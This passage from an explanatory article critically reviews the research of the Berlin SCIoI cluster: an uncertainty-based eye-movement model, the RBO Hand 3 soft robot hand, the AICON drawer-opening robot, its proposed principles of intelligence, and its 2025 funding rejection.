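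The program handles the first problem, dividing the picture into objects, with a particle filter. This is a method that keeps many complete guesses, called particles, and gives more weight to those that agree with new measurements. The model uses 50 guesses, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose a man in a red shirt stands in front of a red wall:

- Guess A treats the whole man as one object.
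- Guess B treats the shirt as a separate object.
- Guess C treats the shirt as part of the wall.

A new measurement arrives, and the edges in the three guesses lie on average 2, 4 and 8 pixels from the measured ones. The filter weights each guess by one divided by its distance, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. B and C both put an edge at the man's collar, so the probability of an edge there is 0.43. The model measures its uncertainty about the edge by entropy:

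H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when the guesses all agree and 1 when they are evenly split. Here it is 0.99.

Now the gaze lands on the man. The model takes a sharper measurement of the object under the gaze, and the distances are 1, 10 and 20 pixels. Multiplying the old weights by 1, 0.1 and 0.05 and scaling again gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. The probability of an edge at the collar falls to 0.06 and the uncertainty to 0.32. (The full model also gives some kinds of measurement more influence than others, shifts every guess to follow the motion in the video, and replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones.)

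The second problem is choosing where to look next. For each object, the program multiplies three things: how close it is to the current gaze, how eye-catching it is, and how uncertain its edges are. It averages the result over the object, gives larger objects a bonus, and adds this to the object's score in every frame, along with random noise. The first object to reach a score of 4 becomes the target of the next saccade, and all scores return to zero.

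People usually take longer to prepare a saccade back to where they have just looked than one that continues in the same direction. Earlier models had to build in this delay, commonly with a rule called inhibition of return, which suppresses recently visited places. Modellers add the rule partly because their programs would otherwise keep selecting the most eye-catching spot. In the Berlin model, the delay results from the drop in uncertainty, without such a rule.

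Suppose closeness, salience and size together contribute 0.5 per frame for the man in the red shirt. The team rescales uncertainty so that it never falls below one third, which leaves 0.99 almost unchanged and turns 0.32 into 0.55. Before the gaze has landed on him, the man gains about 0.5 per frame and reaches 4 in about 8 frames, or 0.27 seconds. At the lower uncertainty, he gains 0.27 per frame and needs almost 15 frames, or 0.49 seconds. If he moves while the gaze is elsewhere, the guesses about his edges begin to differ again and the delay shrinks. The preprint version, *A Robotics-Inspired Scanpath Model Reveals the Importance of Uncertainty* (2024), shows this in a video of dancers, where an object's uncertainty drops almost to the minimum when the gaze arrives and rises again after it leaves.

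The team recorded the eye movements of 10 people watching 43 short videos. They used 10 of the videos to choose the model's settings and the other 33 to test it.

| Measure, on the 33 test videos | People | Model | Used to choose the settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| time between saccades, mean | 433 ms | 390 ms | yes |
| time between saccades, median | 316 ms | 332 ms | yes |
| size of saccades, mean | 3.40° | 3.70° | yes |
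| size of saccades, median | 2.90° | 2.81° | yes |
| balance between background, new objects, current object and returns | | similar | partly |
| longer pause before turning back | yes | yes | no |
| first object looked at | | same as most people in 24 of 33 videos | no |

The "partly" matters because Mengers and colleagues later list the balance among the things the model captures without further fitting, although they had used it, on the 10 tuning videos, to choose how much uncertainty should count. Earlier models also reproduced the balance using an inhibition rule, so it isn't evidence for uncertainty over inhibition.

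The model matched people on the first object in 24 of 33 videos (73%), far above the 24% expected by chance. But its measure of what is eye-catching comes from a neural network trained on data about where people look, which may explain some of the agreement. Comparing the full model with that network alone would show whether it does. The pause before turning back is better evidence, since nobody adjusted the model to produce it.

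The team then removed parts of the model. After removing uncertainty, it retuned the other settings so that the basic eye-movement statistics still matched, lowering the decision threshold from 4.0 to 3.0 and the noise from 0.4 to 0.3. Without this retuning, a worse result might only have meant that the old settings no longer suited the model. The version without uncertainty spent too long inspecting the current object, and the pause reversed, with longer waits before saccades that continued in the same direction. When uncertainty had too much influence, the model rarely examined the current object further.

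Removing the sharper measurement at the gaze position cut the connection from eye movements back to object perception. Even after the team raised the threshold to 5.5 to compensate, inspections became much more frequent and the pause disappeared. Of the results in both studies, this one most directly supports the claim that the interconnection itself is important.

The team also varied the information the model used to find objects. Removing the cues from colour and motion changed little. Without the semantic cue for the whole scene, which groups a person and their clothes together, the model looked at the background more and lost the characteristic pattern of pauses. Mengers and colleagues conclude that people's attention works mainly on meaningful objects. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the semantic cue came from large neural networks published in 2023 and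 the colour cue from a simple method published in 2004. A better colour method might have made the colour cue more useful.

### What a successful model proves

A model and a person can behave alike through different mechanisms, as Braitenberg's two carts do when they turn towards the lamp. Webb's 2001 paper therefore distinguishes how well a model's behaviour matches an animal's from how accurately the model represents the animal's mechanism.

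At least three things could explain the pause before turning back. One is the inhibition rule. Another is saccadic momentum, a general tendency for the eyes to keep going the same way, which Mengers and colleagues mention. They propose a third, uncertainty. The afterimages also have a rival explanation in Cohen-Duwek and Spitzer's model, which relies on filling-in, the spreading of colour across an area bounded by edges.

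The removal experiments are weaker evidence about human vision than they seem. They show what happens to the model without uncertainty, but the result applies to people only if the rest of the model works like the rest of human vision. The team states this assumption and claims only that the two are alike in how information flows, not in their neurons. But if people also have an inhibition mechanism, a person who stopped tracking uncertainty might still pause before looking back.

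The team's treatment of saccadic momentum shows why adjusting a model to fit the data weakens a test. People often make several saccades in the same direction, and the original model didn't. So the team multiplied the model's sensitivity in the direction of the last saccade by up to 2.5. The model then matched the human pattern, "unsurprisingly", in the paper's own word, so the match doesn't help explain why people do this. More usefully, the model's other results stayed much the same, which suggests that they don't depend on having left momentum out.

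New experiments could distinguish between the explanations. If uncertainty causes the pause, people should return sooner to an object that moved or became partly hidden while they were looking elsewhere. A simple inhibition rule, which depends only on where and when someone last looked, predicts no such difference. To find out which objects attention works on, Mengers and colleagues propose measuring how people respond to small changes in contrast inside and outside the object they are looking at.

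SCIoI counts the two studies as support for a broader claim, that active interconnections are a principle of intelligence, and cites the models' "expressive and predictive power". Predictive power is good evidence for this, but expressive power is weaker evidence, because a framework that can express models of illusions, eye movements and group opinions can probably express many wrong models too. The case for the principle would be stronger if models without active interconnections failed in a fair comparison. Removing the sharper measurement is a first step towards such a test.

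As evidence builds up over many studies, SCIoI plans to narrow down the candidate mechanisms partly by relating differences between systems to differences in their behaviour. The lockbox suits this approach because cockatoos and robots can work on the same box. *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a lockbox robot with components for perception, control and planning, and notes that connecting the same components differently can produce qualitatively different behaviour. So a biologist who knew a cockatoo's components would still need to find out how they were connected.

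Suppose a box has five bolts that open in only one order, and a cockatoo has to discover the order by trying them. A program that picks a closed bolt at random each time needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 attempts on average. One that also remembers which bolts have just failed needs only 10. If cockatoos average about 10, that rules out the first program. But a program that tries the bolts from left to right also averages 10 when the order is random. To distinguish the two remaining programs, the experimenter could build boxes in which the rightmost closed bolt is always the one that opens. The left-to-right program would then need 15 attempts, while the program that remembers failures would still average 10. If the birds still needed about 10, that would rule out the left-to-right program too.

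## Robot results and the response from outside the cluster

SCIoI has proposed eight candidate principles of intelligence and supports each with both its own results and older research. The two vision models are based on the first principle, active interconnections.

| Candidate principle | In plain words | An example SCIoI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Active interconnections | parts exchange information in ways that depend on the state of the whole system | the robot that won the Amazon Picking Challenge |
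| Multiple computational paradigms | different kinds of computation, such as neural and mechanical, handle different parts of a problem | a soft robot hand |
| Agent-environment computation | an agent uses its surroundings to make a task simpler | a robot that learns a task from one demonstration |
| Adaptive representations | an agent represents the world differently for different tasks | people who see a neutral face as smiling in a friendly context |
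| Multimodality | several senses work together | a robot that tracks a drawer by sound when its view is blocked |
| Multi-timescale computation | fast and slow processes run side by side | fish that dive in an instant, in a school that keeps making waves long afterwards |
| Incremental assembly of capabilities | solutions to simple problems combine into solutions to hard ones | federated learning, in which many computers jointly fit one model |
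| Adaptation of structure | a system adds, removes or rebuilds parts after lasting changes | brain areas for vision that people reuse for reading |

The support is uneven. SCIoI itself calls its robotics evidence for the last candidate "circumstantial". Federated learning is an odd example of incremental assembly, because it divides the data rather than the problem. Each computer must still fit all the model's parameters, so none starts with a simpler version of the problem. Under multimodality, SCIoI lists a study in which nonverbal behaviour in teaching raised learners' motivation but did not help them learn.

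The candidates also overlap. SCIoI describes multimodality as a special case of adaptive representations and a result of active interconnections, so one successful robot can count as evidence for all three principles. SCIoI expects a ninth principle and says that new findings could remove some of the eight. The cluster's final report, *Developing Perspectives on Intelligence*, announced on its homepage, describes the candidates in detail.

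### The soft hand

People tend to use the table when they pick something up from it. In an earlier study by Brock's laboratory, participants chose one of three strategies in more than 78% of 3,400 trials. In a top grasp, the fingertips touch the table and slide inwards along it. In a flip grasp, the thumb holds one side of the object while the fingers lift the other. In an edge grasp, the hand slides a flat object to the edge of the table and grips it from the side.

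In *RBO Hand 3*, Puhlmann, Harris and Brock (2022) explain why contact helps by using an idea from the roboticist Matthew Mason, who compared actions that use contact in this way to a funnel. Suppose a robot can locate a box only to within 3 centimetres. If it pushes the box until it meets a wall, the robot can locate it exactly in that direction, wherever the box started, without a better camera.

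Small position errors can make a stiff robot hand press hard on a surface. If a finger behaves like a spring, the contact force is its stiffness multiplied by its position error. A finger with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre that is aimed 5 millimetres too low presses on the table with 50 newtons, enough to lift a five-kilogram weight. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the same error produces only 1 newton.

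The laboratory's third soft hand, RBO Hand 3, has fingers of silicone and fabric that bend when air flows into them. It has 16 independently controlled movements, compared with seven in the second version and one in the first. Its controller sets the mass of air in each chamber, not the pressure. If an object squeezes a chamber to 90% of its volume, the pressure of the trapped air rises by about 11%, and the finger pushes back harder without any new command. The cluster uses the term "mechanical computation" for this process, in which the programmer decides how the hand would close in empty space and contact with an object determines where each finger ends up.

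The hand's thumb reached all ten positions in the Kapandji test, which doctors use to assess patients' hands after a stroke or surgery. The hand also reproduced all 33 grasps in a standard catalogue of human grasps, each three times in a row, while its predecessor had managed 31. But an operator held every object in place while the hand closed, so this tested how many postures the hand can take, not whether it can find objects and pick them up.

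In a more telling experiment, Puhlmann and colleagues mounted the hand on a robot arm and gave the arm one recorded movement for each of the three human strategies. The arm replayed these movements without using sensors to correct them, and the hand picked up a large variety of objects. Since the commands for each strategy stayed the same, differences in the fingers' final positions must have come from the hand's materials and its contact with the objects. They call these grasps reliable but give no success rate, and they didn't test a stiff hand with the same movements. In the flip grasp, the robot also held objects with the backs of its fingers, which people rarely do.

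It isn't clear how much of this success depended on studying people. A rival soft hand, the BCL-26, had already achieved the top Kapandji score and every grasp in the catalogue. Ideas also evidently moved in both directions between biology and robotics before any rule required it. SCIoI writes that biologists discovered how people rely on contact and that roboticists then built machines that did the same. But according to Puhlmann and colleagues, their second robot hand exploited contact with tables and walls, and they found that the same principle underlies human grasping. SCIoI dates the human study to 2016, three years before the cluster began.

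The communications team adds that the hand led to "a new hypothesis about how humans manipulate tools", which biologists could now test. The team doesn't state the hypothesis or report a test. The analytic-synthetic loop stopped a step earlier here than in the study of visual illusions.

### Opening a drawer without a plan

The cluster's most celebrated robot result comes from a 2025 paper by Mengers and Brock, which won a best paper award at ICRA, a major robotics conference. The paper uses AICON, the framework behind the vision models, for choosing actions as well as for perception. A robot arm with RBO Hand 3, a camera and a force sensor must open a drawer 20 centimetres. Its initial estimates of where the handle is and which way the drawer slides are uncertain.

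The programmer specifies only the goal, as a cost to reduce:

cost = (q − 20)²

where q is how far the drawer is open, in centimetres. A closed drawer has a cost of 400, and opening it by one centimetre would reduce this to 361. But moving the arm opens the drawer only if the hand is holding it. While the hand is empty, the steepest way to reduce the cost therefore runs through getting a grasp. If the robot is too unsure of the handle's position to grasp it, the steepest way runs through looking from another angle. The robot looks, approaches, grasps and pulls, though no programmer wrote those steps down in that order.

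Mengers and Brock ran seventy trials, ten for each scenario. In some scenarios they gave the robot poor information or noisy sensors. In others they moved the cabinet or pulled the drawer out of the robot's hand. The robot failed three times, a success rate of 96%, and all three failures came from things the model left out, such as the arm colliding with itself. A single failure changes a scenario's success rate by ten percentage points, so the overall rate is more informative than the rate for each scenario.

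The team compared the robot with two planners. One calculated the whole movement in advance and did badly both with poor information and with disturbances. The other first made exploratory movements to reduce uncertainty. It worked well with poor information but had trouble when someone took the drawer out of the robot's hand. The paper includes no comparison with a robot that had learned the task from data.

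AICON also solved about 130 randomly generated problems in Blocks World, a classic test for planning programs in which blocks must be moved one at a time into a target arrangement. Some problems needed at least 35 moves, and AICON's solutions were close to the shortest possible. If block A should go on block C but B is on top of A, A can't be moved, so the steepest path leads through removing B. The program finds this subgoal without looking ahead. It does badly when subgoals compete. Mengers and Brock accept that planning is still required for puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, where the player must temporarily undo progress, and for tasks with actions that can't be reversed.

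Two experiments tested whether the interconnections matter. When Mengers and Brock disabled active interconnections, performance fell sharply, especially in tasks that required a new viewpoint or a grasp, though they ran each version only five times per setting. The earlier lockbox robot in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems* was allowed 20 manipulation steps to open a joint. Versions with more active interconnections succeeded more often and took fewer steps. Most of the rise in the success rate to 90% came from a link between perception and control that let the robot improve its estimate of where to grasp.

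These are good engineering results, because the basic components stayed the same while the connections changed. But a new link can also give a robot information it lacked. To show that the link must be active, the experimenters would need to compare it with a fixed link that carries the same information whatever the robot is doing.

A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*, tested AICON in conditions nobody had considered when designing the model. A simulated robot had to keep a set distance from a target that it could see but whose distance it couldn't measure. The team added obstacles, made the target move and changed the robot's sensors and motors. The robot behaved appropriately in 16 of 17 scenarios. In the remaining one it controlled its acceleration but couldn't measure its velocity. Its speed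 after time t is

v(t) = v(0) + the sum of all accelerations up to t,

and nothing in the model revealed the starting speed v(0). An acceleration of zero is compatible with standing still and with drifting at a metre per second.

That failure is useful because the paper identifies exactly why it happened. The failure also shows a limit of the approach. The engineers chose a problem simple enough that they could identify every relevant regularity, and the paper acknowledges that a system can generalize only within the regularities it contains. A cockatoo facing its first lockbox has no engineer to supply them. AICON offers an account of how an agent might combine regularities it already has, but not of how it acquires them, which is probably a large part of intelligence.

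### From a better robot to a theory of intelligence

SCIoI's most impressive contest result came four years before the cluster began work, when Brock's team won the first Amazon Picking Challenge in 2015. Twenty-six teams entered robots that had to pick items off warehouse shelves, and the Berlin team scored almost twice as many points as the runner-up from MIT. SCIoI attributes the robot's robustness to "a rudimentary implementation" of active interconnections.

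The win can't have resulted from the cluster's rule, and it is weak evidence for the principle. The teams' robots differed in grippers, cameras and software, and probably in how long people had rehearsed with them. Any of these differences could explain a large lead. The lockbox experiment is less spectacular but provides better evidence about interconnections, because fewer things changed between versions.

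Even if active interconnections improved every robot they were tried in, that wouldn't show that cockatoos or people use them. Shared mistakes would be better evidence, since many mechanisms can open a drawer but fewer will have trouble with the same puzzles. Mengers and Brock point to one such parallel. Their system copes with long sequences of moves but not with competing subgoals. Studies of people with Parkinson's disease found a similar pattern in tower puzzles, and great apes show limited foresight in sequential tasks. The parallel is suggestive, but it draws on studies of different puzzles. The cluster could test it by giving people the same 130 block problems and checking whether they waste moves on the ones where AICON does.

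### One demonstration against a thousand

SCIoI made its strongest claims about artificial intelligence in its application for renewal. SCIoI's *Research Proposal (2026-2032)* dates the application to August 2024 and describes it as a snapshot of ongoing work, so the comparisons in it are best read as statements about robot learning at that time.

SCIoI reports that its robot learned to solve a manipulation benchmark from a single demonstration, while existing deep-learning methods couldn't solve it with 1,000. The Berlin method looks for environmental constraints, such as a surface that guides a part into place. It reproduces contact with them instead of copying the exact path of the hand, so the surface still guides the part if it starts somewhere else.

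The thousand-to-one ratio overstates the difference in how much information the two robots had. The Berlin robot started with its designers' knowledge that contacts matter and how to recognize them, whereas the learned systems had to extract more from their examples. The ratio therefore reflects the value of built-in knowledge as much as the efficiency of learning. The result is no less useful to someone who needs a robot to do the job now.

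The other comparison concerns turning objects within the hand. SCIoI contrasts its soft hand, which needs only simple computations, with a deep-learning system from 2023 that required hundreds of years of simulated experience. It calls its own solution more robust and more general. But the two systems differ in both hand and software. Putting the learned controller on the soft hand would help separate the effects of each, and might work better than either system. The cluster's robot also learns, starting from one demonstration and improving through practice.

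Both comparisons used competing systems from 2023 and 2024. The field changes a lot in two years, so the results don't establish that the Berlin methods beat the learned robots of 2026. Brock remains publicly sceptical. In an interview summarised in SCIoI's *Robots that dance, but can’t pour juice*, he argues that videos of humanoid robots doing backflips give a misleading impression of what such machines can do. He may well be right about the videos, but settling which methods work better would require running current learned systems and the Berlin robots on the same tasks and reporting how much engineering each one needed.

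### The rule and the publication record

Eighty-one percent of SCIoI's publications connect two or more disciplines, which is a sign of cooperation. But testing the founding rule would require knowing what share of findings ended up in a working artifact, and SCIoI doesn't give that figure in its account of its achievements.

SCIoI's examples suggest that practice varied a good deal. The robot fish fits the rule well. In another project, researchers used tracking devices and head-mounted cameras to follow groups of people foraging in deep snow at −20°C. They found that people who were having success relied less on what others were doing. This is an interesting result about collective behaviour, but the equipment was only used to observe the foragers and didn't embody a theory of them. Elsewhere, researchers used recordings of brain activity to show that people represent a partner's expected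 behaviour differently when acting with the partner than when acting alone. SCIoI lists this as support for adaptive representations without mentioning an artifact built from it.

Such work may be as good as anything the cluster built. But it suggests that the rule was more an ambition than a requirement for every project, and that some of the evidence for the principles came from ordinary analytic science.

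### The funding decision of May 2025

SCIoI says it presented its plans for 2026 to 2032 to the DFG in Bonn on 30 January 2025, with live robot demonstrations. On 22 May the Excellence Commission, made up of researchers and government ministers, rejected the proposal.

Existing clusters fared better than new proposals in the competition. Seventy of 98 proposals succeeded, according to *Decisions in the Second Round of Competition under the Excellence Strategy* (2025), a joint announcement by Germany's research foundation (DFG) and science council (Wissenschaftsrat). All 57 existing clusters applied for renewal and 45 (79%) succeeded, compared with 25 of 41 new proposals (61%). More than 400 researchers, most from outside Germany, reviewed the applications. The announcement states that scientific quality was the only criterion but gives no reasons for individual decisions.

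The cluster's communications team gave its own explanation, writing that the decision "underscores a broader truth" that research across disciplines often challenges established structures. This fits poorly with the funders' remark that most of the selected clusters are interdisciplinary consortia. SCIoI may have combined more distant disciplines than most, and some reviewers may have disliked that, but nothing in the published record shows it.

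Berlin's state government replied in July to Brauner's *Entscheidungen im Exzellenzwettbewerb* (2025), a written question from a member of the state parliament. It described SCIoI and a Berlin catalysis cluster, which also lost its funding, as outstandingly successful projects that had not prevailed in a hard competition. Five of Berlin's ten proposals had succeeded. The government planned no additional money at that point, but said the clusters could apply to the Einstein Foundation Berlin.

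None of these documents cites the synthetic approach as a reason for the decision. Reviewers may have doubted the method, the plans for the next seven years or something else, or simply preferred other proposals. The decision is therefore poor evidence about whether building is a good way to understand intelligence.

Unsuccessful clusters receive two more years of funding, at 70% of the original annual amount in 2026 and 30% in 2027. SCIoI reports that Technische Universität Berlin has founded a permanent Institute for Intelligent Systems, with financial support, to continue the cluster's structures.

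### Attention from other scientists and the press

The ICRA award is the clearest sign of outside approval for the cluster's robotics. But it recognises a contribution to robotics, and a jury can admire a drawer-opening robot without accepting that it reveals a principle shared with cockatoos. The experiments with the soft hand, the drawer and the simulated robot all come from Brock's own laboratory. A group with no stake in active interconnections could add a lot of evidence by building the same system and testing it on a task of its own.

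SCIoI says that Amazon's robotics research adopted its method for modelling manipulation, and that the company donated money for technology and education. The method it cites dates from 2017, so this success, like the picking contest, draws on work that predates the cluster.

SCIoI also says that its success in uniting disciplines has inspired other research centres to adopt parts of its methodology, but it doesn't name the centres or the parts. It names partners, including the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT and a centre for diverse intelligences at the University of St Andrews, but partners don't necessarily adopt its methodology. If another centre had begun to require that its findings be turned into artifacts, SCIoI could easily name it, and this would be a strong endorsement of the approach.

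Journalists have mostly been interested in particular findings and people. In 2021, according to SCIoI, the *New York Times* covered a study by cluster researchers of Mexican fish that make waves together to scare off predators. SCIoI's 2026 press list includes a *ZEIT WISSEN* podcast on humanoid robots and a *DIE ZEIT* interview about free will. This coverage suggests that the group is productive and visible, but it isn't an outside assessment of the group's method. The most developed criticism of understanding by building comes from van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues, who address a general view in cognitive science and not the Berlin cluster's robots.
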